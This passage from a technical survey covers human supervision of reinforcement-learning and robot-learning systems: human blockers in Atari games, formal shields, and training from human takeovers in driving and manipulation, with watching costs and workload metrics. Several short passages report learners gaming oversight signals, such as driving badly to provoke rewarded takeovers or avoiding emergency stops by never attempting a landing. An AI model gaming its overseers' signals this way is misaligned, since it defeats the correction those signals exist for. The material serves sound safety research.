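Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the learner still needed a blocker after a person had taught it what to avoid. The person blocked catastrophes at first, and afterwards the learner only received a penalty for causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could win in a game. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped.

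In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new data. A learner that avoids the forbidden zone stops producing examples of it, and later updates can erase what it learned about avoiding the zone. The researchers checked this by counting the catastrophes that a trained learner attempted and the blocker stopped. The learner made 12 attempts per 1,000 games while it was still learning, and 3 after they switched learning off. When they also removed the randomness from its choices, it made none. When they removed the randomness but left learning on, it made 79, so chance alone could not explain the attempts. Long after the learner had mastered the game, the probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

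### What the watching costs

The blocker needs enough examples of catastrophes, and the person has to sit through everything that happens between them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the watching time C as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the blocker needs for training. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

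The value of ρ was low because a learner new to Pong constantly enters the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the learner had mostly stopped doing so, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 111 days of continuous watching. Training a blocker therefore takes longer when the learner is already careful.

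N is larger when the catastrophes are more varied. The second and fourth rows below are for an illustrative case with ten kinds of catastrophe that look so different that each needs its own 120 examples.

| Case | t (seconds) | ρ | N | Watching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong as tested | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Ten kinds of catastrophe | 0.8 | 166 | 1,200 | 44 hours |
| Learner that already avoids the catastrophe | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
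| Ten kinds, careful learner | 0.8 | 100,000 | 1,200 | 3 years |

Some dangers also appear late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, learners at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds a frame, it would take about two and a half years.

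It follows from the formula that catastrophes should be made more frequent while the person is watching, which is possible in a simulator. In Space Invaders, the penalties taught the learner to stay to the left of the leftmost barrier, so it rarely had the chance to shoot the other two. The researchers estimated that waiting for examples involving those two barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the player in the center or on the right. On a physical robot, the equivalent would be to set up near-accidents on purpose.

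### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) avoids the labeling by using a shield. Before training starts, people write a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. A computer then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the learner can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states and allows everything else.

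One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at the fastest inflow would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, which is still safe, but from 94 to 100, which is not. The computer derived this limit, which was not written into the rule, in under a second, and the learner never had to overflow the tank to discover it.

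The proof holds only if the environment does nothing that the model excludes. If the pipe could deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The method also ignores any danger missing from the rule. A learned blocker needs no such model, only a person who recognizes danger when it appears, but there is no proof that the blocker will recognize the next case. Its failures are also harder to foresee. An engineer can measure the inflow and compare it with the model, but nobody could have predicted the blocker's failure at the top of the Road Runner screen by inspecting its parameters.

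Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on small grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. It therefore avoided the errors on unfamiliar images that made the Road Runner blocker fail. A shield for a towel-folding robot could not do the same, because the robot has no direct readout of how many layers are in its gripper.

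Newer software reduces the work of writing the model. The tools in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generate it from a small grid world with a single command, and the user never has to inspect it. This works because the rules of a grid world already exist as code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the term "shield" for shields that developers build from experience instead of proof, which would include the blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained.

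Both 2017 papers keep their safeguard on after training. *Guided by Guardrails* (2025) examines what a simulated robot has learned once the safeguard is removed. Its safeguard is a control barrier function, a formula that adjusts any action that would take the robot out of a safe region. A robot trained with a standard learning algorithm failed to reach its goal with or without the safeguard. With a different training scheme, the safeguard rarely had to act by the end, because the robot had learned to avoid the obstacle by itself.

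### Takeovers in simulated driving and manipulation

In later experiments, the supervisor usually takes over and shows the learner what to do. In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) found that a simulated drone learned faster from demonstrations combined with interventions than from standard supervised learning.

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe a method for simulated driving that uses no reward from the task. The method was first published in 2023. When a person takes over, training assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it replaced, then spreads these values to the steps that led there. They first tried giving a reward of +1 for every step under human control, but the learner then drove badly all the time because this made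 the person take over.

An unsupervised learner, trained with an algorithm called TD3, crashed about 1,740 times in a million training steps. With a person ready to take over, the new method crashed about 77 times in 40,000 steps, and it reached the destination in 86% of test drives, against 70% for TD3. Much of the reduction in total crashes came from needing only 1/25 as many steps, since the crash rates were similar, at 1.7 per 1,000 steps without the person and 1.9 with one. The person may well have prevented crashes early in training, though, because the unsupervised average includes a long later period in which that learner had probably improved. The human driver who supplied the demonstrations crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps.

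Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, made danger easier to spot by drawing, every second, the path the car would take if it repeated its current action. The person takes over if the path ends in a crash. Training then applies the correction to the next few predicted positions as well as the present one. After 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes, the car completed 76% of test drives, and the person had steered for 2,900 of those steps. The method of Peng and colleagues reached 46% in the same number of steps, with 4,900 under human control.

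These gains in speed do not refute the 2017 labor estimate, because training a policy to complete three in four drives is much easier than training one without any catastrophes. Some driving experiments do not test a person's judgment of danger. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), for example, people took the wheel at fixed intervals, up to a set total.

A learner that receives only the supervisor's stop signal can fail in a different way. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a spacecraft that triggers an emergency stop if it descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid stops kept away from the ground and never landed. The less the stops reveal about the task, the more policies there are that avoid them without accomplishing it. Pronovost and colleagues therefore also penalized the learner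 for departing from an earlier policy that already contained some information about how to land. With this added penalty, the learner landed.

Many simulated trials also simulate the supervisor, often with a program that steps in when an action is much worse than the best one available. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) compared this assumption with the behavior of eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks. The people mostly stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress, and single bad actions explained their timing poorly. Their corrections were also worse than demonstrations. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with a simulated supervisor that reacts to stalled progress as with real people, though six methods make a small test. This implies that ordinary takeovers are poor labels of danger for a learned blocker, because someone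 helping a stuck robot may be marking only a delay, whereas the 2017 supervisors had a written definition of catastrophe to apply.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) hands more of the supervisor's job to a second learned program, which determines when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control. This program trains alongside the policy, and a person can still take over from both.

### Speed, fatigue and unlisted dangers

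The Atari supervisors could slow the game down, but a person supervising a physical robot can't slow a falling glass. If each judgment takes 0.8 seconds, a robot arm that receives 50 commands a second would carry out 40 of them before the person had assessed the first. In the driving simulator, the predicted path gives the supervisor some warning. Cai and colleagues found that a simple physics formula, which assumes that all other traffic stands still, worked almost as well as the full simulator for drawing this path. There is no comparably simple formula for predicting how cloth will move.

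A four-and-a-half-hour session with the researchers themselves at the controls also provides little evidence about a paid supervisor's working week. Peng and colleagues assume that the person pays attention throughout training. They removed the random variation from their learner's actions because participants found it exhausting to monitor. In one driving simulator, a version that kept the randomness completed 20% of test drives, compared with 73% for the version without it.

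The counts include only the kinds of catastrophe that the researchers defined in advance. In Pong, zero catastrophes means that the paddle never entered one strip of the screen. A person supervising a robot in a kitchen may recognize a danger that no one had listed, but a blocker trained earlier has no example of it and a shield has no rule for it. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person back whenever the learner reaches unfamiliar territory, such as a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. Like the theorems on asking for help, this approach depends on a program that reliably recognizes what is unfamiliar.

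## Laboratory trials of learning from human takeovers

A supervisor who takes the controls shows the robot what to do as well as what to avoid, whereas blocking an action shows only what to avoid. The robot can then learn to copy the supervisor's actions directly through imitation learning. Researchers have built several systems on this idea, which differ in how they treat the parts of the recording where the robot acted by itself and in how soon the robot runs on what it has learned.

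### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger requires a person to label every state, which takes a lot of work with a robot arm. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that at 20 commands a second, one 30-second attempt leaves 600 states to label. The person also has to guess each movement without seeing its effect.

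Labelling during the attempt causes a different problem, because control keeps switching between the expert and the policy. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that a driver feels this switching as lag and starts to overcorrect, so the recorded steering no longer matches the driver's normal steering.

HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated") leaves the switch to the person. The action carried out is

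g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o),

where π_H is the person, π_N is the policy in training, o stands for the policy's sensor readings, and g(x) is 1 while the person judges the situation x to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. Only the actions recorded while g(x) = 1 join the original demonstrations in the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between parked cars, placed about every 30 metres on a two-lane road. Training began with 10,000 recorded actions of ordinary driving and continued for five rounds of about 2,000 more each. In simulation, the car trained with HG-DAgger left the road and hit obstacles less often per metre than cars trained with DAgger or plain imitation. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag had made the driver's labels less accurate.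 They also trained a real car, with a safety driver on board and obstacles that existed only in software.

Kelly and colleagues call the method unsuitable where people cannot recognise danger and react quickly. They also recorded how much several copies of the policy disagreed each time a person took over. They calculated a threshold of doubt from the last quarter of these readings and used it to judge where the finished policy was likely to drive badly.

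### Weighting what the robot did by itself

HG-DAgger discards the robot's actions between takeovers. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that this can backfire, because a policy trained without those actions may behave quite differently from the one the person was correcting, and so make new mistakes in situations where nobody has corrected it. Training on the robot's own actions helps bring it back to situations where the corrections apply.

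Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) keeps two sets of data, one from takeovers and one from everything else, and draws equally from both in every training batch. If takeovers make up 10% of the recorded steps, each takeover step counts nine times as much as each of the other steps. Takeovers get this extra weight because their timing tends to show which parts of a task are hard. Many tasks contain bottlenecks, such as pushing a coffee pod into its slot, where only a precise sequence of movements works. People tend to take over when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through.

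Mandlekar and his co-authors could not get to their robots during the pandemic, so remote operators steered simulated arms by moving a smartphone. On a threading task and a coffee-machine task, policies trained on takeovers did better than policies trained on the same number of samples from complete demonstrations.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, refined the weighting in a system called Sirius, which gives every recorded step one of four labels:

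- demonstration, for the recordings made before the robot starts working;
- takeover, for steps under human control;
- pre-takeover, for the robot's last 15 actions before a person stepped in;
- robot, for everything else.

Sirius treats the robot's last fifteen actions before a takeover as bad examples, because the person presumably took over in response to something the robot had just done. Fifteen actions take about two seconds, which was the average reaction time of the trial's only operator. With a slower operator, some mistakes would fall outside this window and count as ordinary robot actions.

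Each label c has a share P(c) of the recorded data and a target share P*(c) of the training. The weight of a step is

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c).

Liu and colleagues set the target share for takeovers at one half and for pre-takeover steps at zero. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. The table shows the three methods applied to an invented dataset in which 20% of the steps come from demonstrations and 10% from takeovers.

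| Label | Share of the recordings | Share of training in HG-DAgger | Share in IWR | Share in Sirius | Weight of one step in Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 67% | 11% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeover | 10% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-takeover | 5% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot | 65% | 0% | 36% | 30% | 0.46 |

In simulation, removing the special treatment of any one label made the policy worse. The policy performed best when takeovers made up half of the training. Liu and her co-authors suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves too little variety.

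The trials also compared rules for deleting attempts when storage runs out. The limit was 500 attempts, and one task produced more than 3,000. Deleting the attempts with the fewest takeovers worked best. It matched or beat keeping everything, and training converged in half the time. Deleting the attempts with the most takeovers did worse, although it left the cleanest recordings.

### Success and workload over three rounds

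Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two with a real arm, which fitted gears onto shafts and packed coffee pods into a drawer. They started with 30 to 80 demonstrations per task. The robot then worked under supervision for three rounds. Each round lasted until the number of takeover steps equalled a third of the number of steps in the demonstrations, and a new policy was ready at the end of it.

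Every attempt succeeded with the person stepping in. The researchers measured the policy by letting it work alone, and its success rate rose over the rounds in all four tasks. They report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. Because testing takes so long, the real-robot figures come from 32 attempts by one trained policy per method, so luck in training could account for part of the gap.

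Workload, measured as the percentage of steps under human control, fell from round to round, and it fell more with Sirius than with IWR. In the simulated nut-assembly task, takeovers also became rarer and shorter. Liu and colleagues measure the frequency of takeovers separately because each switch of control demands concentration, even if the person steers only briefly.

The journal version of the paper, by Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024), adds a study in simulation with twelve students, each of whom recorded 50 demonstrations and supervised 150 attempts at nut assembly. Although the robot did most of the work in the supervised attempts, policies trained on a single student's data succeeded between 44.8% and 72.7% of the time, depending on the student. Data drawn from all twelve students produced a worse policy than the same amount of data from the best third of the group.

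### Fine-tuning or starting again

After each round, developers can either continue training the current policy or train a new one on all the data. Continuing is quicker but risks catastrophic forgetting. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two options directly. It describes a mobile robot with two arms and a matching pair of small arms for the operator. The small arms follow the robot's movements while the policy is in control, so the operator can take over at any moment without first lining them up. They also pass on some of the force the robot encounters.

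The robot had to put metal bars in a bin, which stood some distance away in the transport task. The table gives success rates for equal numbers of recorded attempts.

| Task | Recorded attempts | Demonstrations only | Takeovers, fine-tuned as data arrived | Takeovers, retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 24 | 61.1% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Picking | 36 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| Transport | 15 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
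| Transport | 20 | 58.3% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

Retraining did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, but the tests are small. In the picking task, the robot started from 18 fixed positions, so one extra success adds 5.6 percentage points. In simulation, where a program replaced the operator, retraining also did better in almost all cases. Wu and colleagues therefore retrain from scratch for the version they intend to use, but fine-tune while they collect data because the operator can then see where the current policy fails.

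The takeovers may not fully explain the lead over demonstrations. Operators in the transport task noticed which starting positions the policy handled badly and reset the robot to those positions, so they also influenced which situations it learned from.

In a toy kitchen, the robot had to open a cabinet, pick up a tomato, place it in a pot and turn a dial. It never completed the whole task when trained on 45 demonstrations, but did so in 30% of tests when trained on 45 recordings that included human takeovers. People had steered for only 52% of the recorded steps in those recordings.

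### Training during the session

In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) let the robot switch to new checkpoints while data collection continues. Their system, TIDE, works on two robot arms with three cameras. Its policy has 3 billion parameters and predicts upcoming camera images as well as movements.

1. Before the session, the researchers train the policy on demonstrations of one task.
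2. The robot attempts the task. An operator with virtual-reality controls can take over, shift the arms from wherever they are and hand back control without restarting the attempt.
3. For every action, the system records whether the person or the policy produced it.
4. At the end of the attempt, the operator confirms whether the task is complete. The system saves the attempt if it is and discards it otherwise.
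5. A training program runs throughout on eight graphics processors and releases a checkpoint after every five accepted attempts. The robot loads it only between attempts.

The policy trains on stretches of 50 consecutive actions, labeled "human" if the person produced all 50 and "policy" if the robot did. The system leaves out mixed stretches. During training, the policy receives the label as an extra input. When the robot works alone, the system always sets this input to "human", so the policy produces the kind of movement it learned to associate with a person's steering.

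Gu and colleagues stress that the label records only who acted, not how well. Setting it to "human" still relies on operators making competent corrections, as Amin and colleagues also assume.

TIDE has no equivalent of the pre-takeover label in Sirius, but leaving out mixed stretches has a similar effect. Each stretch is 50 actions long, at 30 actions a second, so this removes every stretch that begins in the last 1.6 seconds before a takeover. A stretch that began slightly earlier can still end with the robot's mistake, which then enters the data labelled "policy". Corrections shorter than 1.7 seconds are also lost, because they never fill a whole stretch.

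In one task, the robot had to pick up a screwdriver bit and insert it into a holder. The session produced 41 accepted attempts with 38,839 frames, or 21.6 minutes of movement. A person was in control for 1,432 of those frames (3.69%), or 48 seconds. The system drew five-sixths of its training samples from the session and the rest from the earlier demonstrations. It split the session samples equally between "human" and "policy" stretches, so about 42% of all training samples came from those 48 seconds.

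Each session took less than an hour, including resets and training but not the initial setup or the final tests. The training program takes one step for every five recorded frames, and a step lasts about 0.4 seconds. For bit insertion, this comes to roughly 52 minutes of computing, so training probably determined the length of the session.

The other three tasks were folding a towel, hanging a towel on a hanger and packing a metal chain into a box. After each session, the robot made 20 attempts alone from a fixed set of starting positions. Gu and colleagues measured success by the number of fully completed attempts and by task progress, the average share of a task's stages that the robot finished. On task progress, TIDE beat the starting policy in all four tasks. It also beat a policy trained on as much additional demonstration data as the session produced. For bit insertion, collecting that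 much demonstration data would take about 22 minutes of continuous steering, compared with 48 seconds in the session.

To find out whether the labels mattered, the researchers trained two reduced versions for bit insertion.

| Version | Task progress | Stages finished, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 80.0% | 32 |
| Only human-executed data from the session | 67.5% | 27 |
| All session data, without labels for who acted | 65.0% | 26 |

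Adding the robot's own actions without a label therefore gave no better result than leaving them out, but adding them with the label appeared to help. The differences amount to five or six stages in a single task, so the evidence is suggestive but limited.

### Holding the policy fixed did about as well

Gu and colleagues also examined whether updating during the session improves the robot at all. They kept the starting policy unchanged while people supervised it for as long as in a TIDE session, then trained on the recordings with the same labels, filters and number of training steps.

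The resulting policies performed about as well as TIDE's. Task progress was equal for bit insertion and towel hanging, and TIDE was ahead on the other two tasks. Both methods' policies completed the same number of bit insertion attempts, while TIDE's completed one more out of 20 on each towel task and two more on chain packing. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance, and Gu and colleagues call the final performance comparable. They say TIDE's advantage is that it makes improved checkpoints available during the session.

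The updated robot did not come out clearly ahead, even though DAgger's guarantee depends on repeatedly collecting data under the latest policy. Perhaps the policy changed too little in an hour to lead the robot into very different situations. The advantage could grow over weeks of work, but this experiment can't show that. Keeping the policy fixed has practical benefits for a developer who can wait an hour, because the robot's behavior stays the same while the supervisor watches it and there is only one new checkpoint to test.

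### The supervisor as a filter

The operator in TIDE influences training both by steering and by accepting or rejecting each attempt. The system discards attempts that failed, ran out of time or were stopped, and any that the operator chose to record again. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only confirmed successes may introduce selection bias.

The training data would probably be biased toward easy situations. Suppose a chain sometimes tangles so badly that the operator gives up. None of those attempts enters the training data, so the policy trains on few examples of bad tangles and none of the movements that led to the worst ones. But if the operator recovers from a tangle, the attempt counts as a success and the training data include the whole recording, even the robot movements that helped cause the tangle.

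Filtering by success keeps a policy trained to imitate from copying failures. Sirius has a similar dataset without rejecting any attempts, because its operators brought every one to a successful end. Liu and colleagues found that a reinforcement-learning method did poorly on this data, and methods that learn a value function, such as that of Amin and colleagues, generally need examples of bad outcomes as well as good ones.

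The filter also depends on the operator's visual check. If a bit looks properly seated but is loose in its holder, the operator may confirm the attempt, and the policy then trains on the movements that left it loose. Another check, such as tugging on the bit, would catch this error but add a few seconds to each attempt.

### Why fewer takeovers need not mean a better policy

In all three robot systems, people took over less as training went on. Wu and colleagues use this as a practical sign that they can stop collecting data. Several things besides improvement can lower the takeover rate. Improvement is still the natural explanation, and in the last round of HG-DAgger's driving experiment, corrections ran short because the car had learned to avoid trouble.

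The supervisor may become more tolerant. Among the twelve students who supervised Sirius, the share of steps under human control ranged from 19% to 57%. They stepped in 1.8 to 5.2 times per attempt on average and kept control for 7 to 24 steps. Some of this spread may reflect differences in the policies they supervised, but Liu and colleagues attribute it to individual patterns of intervention. If a supervisor moved from the strict end of that range towards the lenient end during a long shift, or stopped paying attention, the share of steps under human control would fall even if the robot had not changed.

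Practice can also reduce the human share of the work. An operator who learns to free a stuck gear in 10 steps instead of 20 halves that share, even if the gear sticks just as often.

The rate also depends on how long the robot takes. If a person steers for 60 steps of a 600-step attempt, the rate is 10%. If a later checkpoint makes the robot hesitate and take 1,200 steps for the same job, 60 steps of steering is only 5%, even though the robot has become worse.

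Leaving out rejected attempts can distort the figure further. The 3.69% for bit insertion covers only the 41 accepted attempts. If the operator had also rejected nine attempts of average length and steered for half of each, the human share over all 50 attempts would have been about 12%. Conversely, when operators deliberately start the robot from positions it handles badly, as they did with RoboCopilot, the rate may stay high while the policy improves.

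Gu and colleagues present the falling takeover rate as a measure of the burden on the supervisor, and note that it does not separate learning from other changes over time. Their evidence that the policy improved comes from tests in which nobody was allowed to take over. The tests of Sirius without human help serve the same purpose.

The rate also understates the operator's burden because it omits most of the work, which is watching the robot. The operator in the bit-insertion session steered for 48 seconds but had to watch at least 21.6 minutes of movement, ready to act throughout. Liu and colleagues also say that their system needs constant monitoring, and that a percentage of steps is a simplistic measure of workload that captures little of the mental effort.

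### Small tests, familiar scenes and forgetting

TIDE's results come from one pair of robot arms, four tasks and one pretrained policy, and Gu and colleagues did not measure how much the results would vary across repeated sessions. With only 20 attempts per method and task, small differences between methods may be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one would take nearly 300 attempts with each policy.

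The operators' skill also matters. Wu and colleagues list the need for a skilled operator as a limitation of their system. The twelve students in the Sirius study were closer to ordinary users, since only four had steered a robot before and each practised for about ten minutes. However, they worked in simulation, where a bad correction does no physical damage.

A correction may also fail to carry over to a new scene. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a VLA on five to eight takeovers per task in a simulated kitchen. Its success rate improved by 40% when the robot started from the same situations where people had corrected it. The improvement did not carry over when the objects were in different positions or the kitchen was different. This is a severe test of fine-tuning, because the training set was tiny and contained only takeovers, whereas IWR, Sirius and TIDE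 all keep the robot's own actions too.

In a method by Bahety and colleagues, the person explains each takeover in words, for example that the mug must stay clear of the coffee machine. A vision-language model turns the explanation and the recording into a small program that scores the robot's planned movements, and the robot carries out the best-scoring one. The policy stays unchanged. In a task with a coffee mug, this raised success to 84% after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28% with at least as many corrections. The method works only for rules about where things are in space, so it can't express how hard to press, for instance. It also fails if the robot misidentifies the objects in the rule.

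None of the TIDE sessions tested whether a robot keeps what it has learned. Each task had its own session and final policy, which the researchers tested but did not train further. Drawing one sample in six from the original demonstrations should slow forgetting, but the comparison in *RoboCopilot* suggests that continued fine-tuning has a drawback even over a few dozen attempts. A robot that updates every five attempts for a month would go through far more updates than in the bit-insertion session, which had about eight checkpoints. Gu and colleagues list long-term retention among the things they did not test.

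## Laboratory trials of reinforcement learning with human corrections

HG-DAgger, Sirius and TIDE train a policy to reproduce what the supervisor did, so the policy also learns any clumsy movements in the corrections. With reinforcement learning, the robot can instead record the supervisor's actions alongside its own, use the reward to estimate how well each tends to turn out, and shift towards the better ones.

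If a person frees a jammed plug in 40 movements when 20 would do, a policy trained by imitation learns to use all 40. With reinforcement learning, the correction leads the robot to a success it might never have reached alone, and the robot can find the shorter way in later attempts. Each attempt on a real robot takes time and wears the hardware, so these methods depend on people to keep the number of attempts low.

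### HIL-SERL, step by step

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that trains one or two robot arms directly on the task. *Science Robotics* published the paper in 2025.

1. The researchers choose the cameras and crop the images to the part of the scene that matters.
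2. A person steers the robot through the task about ten times. This takes five minutes and gives roughly 200 examples of a completed task and 1,000 of an incomplete one. The researchers train a success classifier on them and add examples where it makes mistakes. Its accuracy on test data is generally above 95%.
3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
4. The robot begins to practise. It earns a reward when the classifier detects success and nothing otherwise, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements.
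5. If the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the person takes over with a 3D mouse. The system stores the person's actions in the demonstration buffer and also in a second buffer, which holds everything the robot does in training.
6. A separate program trains the policy throughout, drawing half of each batch from each buffer, and periodically sends the robot a new version.
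7. A scripted movement or a person resets the scene after each attempt. The person takes over less and less, and training ends when the policy stops improving.

The separate buffers stop the robot's own data from swamping the human data, much as IWR's two datasets do.

The training program learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. For each recorded step, it moves Q(s, a) towards

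r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for that step, s′ is the next state, a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher Q. Because a′ comes from the current policy, the method is off-policy, like Q-learning, and can learn from a person's movements or from an attempt made under an old checkpoint.

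The factor γ also makes the robot faster. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, a success 20 steps away is worth about 0.82 and one 40 steps away about 0.67. Training therefore favors the 20-movement way of freeing the plug, although the reward has no term for speed.

Luo, Xu and colleagues also advise supervisors to make brief, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore, because the policy improves faster that way. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, especially early on, because this makes the value estimates too high and training unstable. Presumably the robot overvalues the poor positions it gets itself into because a person rescued the attempt.

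### Training time, success and speed

To compare HIL-SERL with imitation, the researchers trained an HG-DAgger policy on ten of the twelve tasks, with the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers as HIL-SERL. For the other two, where takeovers are hard, they trained policies by plain imitation on 50 and 200 demonstrations. The table shows six of the tasks. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts without help.

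| Task | Training with HIL-SERL | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
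| Handing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL also reached a 100% success rate on the other six tasks. Imitation learning averaged 49.7% across all twelve. Attempts took an average of 9.6 seconds with imitation learning and 5.4 seconds with HIL-SERL. The paper's headline training time of 1 to 2.5 hours excludes the timing belt task, which took 6 hours.

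The robot succeeded in all 100 attempts, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 96%. It also assembled a whole IKEA shelf in all ten attempts, but with so few attempts the true rate could be as low as 69%.

To find out what the corrections contributed, the researchers trained the robot without them on three tasks. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never assembled the dashboard, but it flipped an object in a pan every time. The robot also learned to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Correcting a whip in mid-swing is impractical, so it learned this task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

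People made some tests harder by moving the circuit board during an insertion or forcing the gripper open, and the robot tried again. But Luo, Xu and colleagues did not vary the scenes extensively or test the robot outside its prepared workspace, and they don't know whether the method extends to much longer tasks. They also had to train a policy from scratch for each new task.

### Treating the takeover as the reward

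*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, a method that works without the classifier HIL-SERL needs to recognise success. It gives a negative reward to the action that led to a takeover, so reinforcement learning favours behaviour that leads to fewer takeovers.

If the penalty is −1 and γ is 0.9, the action just before the takeover is worth −1, the one before it −0.9 and the one before that −0.81, so the robot also learns to avoid the earlier actions that led to the takeover. *RLIF* uses the person's decision to step in as the training signal, so it does not assume that the corrections are optimal. According to Luo, Xu and colleagues, in theory a policy trained this way can outperform one trained with DAgger, and the gap tends to widen as the corrections get worse.

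The supervisor's timing matters a great deal under this scheme. An error that nobody notices brings no penalty, so a distracted supervisor in effect rewards it. Pronovost and colleagues also showed, with a simulated spacecraft, that a learner can avoid being stopped by never attempting the task. A human supervisor may partly prevent this. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people mostly step in when a robot stops making progress, so a robot that hovered in a safe place would also be penalized.

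### How RECAP estimates whether an action helped

Large VLAs are harder to train by trial and error than the small networks in HIL-SERL. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published a method for training them called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), which it used to produce its model π\*0.6. The "positive" and "negative" labels that Amin and colleagues attach to a robot's actions come from this work.

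The labels depend on the value function V, a separate model with 670 million parameters. It receives the camera images and the instruction and predicts the total reward from that moment to the end of the attempt. Each step subtracts 1 point, so V = −600 means the robot should need about 600 more steps. The researchers train the model by comparing its predictions with what happened in the recorded attempts. They rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0, but the example here uses whole steps because they are easier to follow.

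The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than V had predicted:

A(oₜ, aₜ) = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊₄₉) + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ).

The advantage is the reward collected over the next 50 steps, plus the value estimated at the end of them, minus the value estimated at the start. At 50 commands a second, those steps take one second. The reward over them is −50 unless the attempt ends within that second, so the advantage is positive if, by these estimates, the robot gets more than 50 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps.

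An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold ε. The table uses an invented threshold of 10 for a robot with about 600 steps left.

| What happens in the next second | V at the start | V one second later | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot makes a quick, clean fold | −600 | −520 | +30 | Positive |
| The robot proceeds as expected | −600 | −550 | 0 | Negative |
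| The robot fumbles a corner | −600 | −580 | −30 | Negative |
| The robot drops the towel | −600 | −700 | −150 | Negative |
| A person takes over and fumbles a corner | −600 | −580 | −30 | Positive |

The last row follows from the rule that every human correction counts as positive.

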